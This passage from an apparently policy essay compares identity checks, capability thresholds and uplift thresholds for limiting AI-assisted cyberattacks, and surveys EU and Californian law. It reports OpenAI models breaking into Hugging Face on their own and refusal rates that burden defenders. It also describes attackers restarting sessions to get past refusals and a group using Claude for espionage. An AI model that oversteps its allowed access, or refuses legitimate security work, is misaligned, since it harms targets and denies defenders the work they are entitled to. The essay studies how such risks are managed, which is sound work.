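Such checks make attackers less anonymous and bans harder to evade. CrowdStrike described groups that start a new session when a model refuses, but a verified user can't switch identities as easily. The group that used Claude for espionage claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Checking the firms and their staff would have tested that claim, although a state could set up a front company that passes.

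An identity check can't establish what someone intends to do or whether they have permission to attack a particular target. OpenAI's threat model includes stolen accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. Attackers can also apply more than once. If each false application has a 20% chance of passing and the outcomes are independent, five applications give attackers a 67% chance of getting at least one account.

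A company could also require users to prove that they control the server they want to test. That would help with a penetration test of the freight company's website. It wouldn't help much with common software, because anyone can install a copy, prove that they own it and use the resulting exploit elsewhere. Monitoring users after they get access is therefore as important as the initial check, particularly when a verified user suddenly begins probing a hundred unrelated companies.

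### Capability or uplift as the trigger

The best argument for capability thresholds is that companies can assess them quickly. OpenAI decided after a few days of evaluations that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, whereas RAND published its trial four months after it ended, and by then newer agents had overtaken it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated evaluations are easy to repeat across models. A company can run them on each version during training, when recruiting 157 people for a trial would be impractical.

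Capability tests can also catch dangers that involve no human attacker. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face weren't helping anyone attack it, so a threshold based on help to a "moderately skilled actor" wouldn't have applied.

Restrictions burden defenders whether or not they hinder attackers. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Its monitors may interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Refusing to help the freight company's employee does little good if criminals can get the same help from an open model.

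An uplift threshold takes those alternatives into account. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks based on this approach. A jailbreak counts as severe only if it provides something not already widely available, or if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it now gives them none because ordinary scanners can detect it.

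A moving baseline describes harm better, but it can also lead companies to accept too much risk. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and poorly protected. If every company reasons this way, each can point to the others while the total risk grows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology avoids this problem, but it also counts help that people could now get elsewhere.

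Uplift thresholds can also miss a danger, because small trials often fail to detect real gains. Capability thresholds aren't always more cautious, though. The agent that Yu and colleagues tested failed to reach the internal network in its only run without a human, but most of the people using it succeeded. A rule that applied only to attacks "without human intervention" could have missed that model.

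A capability test should be enough for a company to restrict a model, because waiting for a trial with users could mean releasing a dangerous model without restrictions. Before loosening restrictions, the company should have evidence of how much more people could do with the model, including defenders. If a trial finds that people can do much more with the model than it can do alone, the company should tighten the rules regardless of the benchmark results.

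### What the law requires

European and American rules require large developers to address cyber risk but largely let them choose how. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A template that METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, drew from the code includes cyber offence among four main risks to assess. The code accepts human uplift studies as one of several methods, so a signatory can use capability tests instead.

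California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that use very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. The law prescribes no particular standards for these documents, according to the California Assembly's (2025) analysis of the bill. For biological and similar weapons, its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level assistance to people, but for cyberattacks it covers a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A model that mainly makes human hackers more effective may therefore fall outside the definition. New York's RAISE Act also builds on companies' own frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

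A Californian developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to have the main duties. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague. A regulator could test whether a company had kept a promise to act when a model raised novices' success by ten percentage points, but would find it much harder to show that the company had broken a promise to act on "material uplift".
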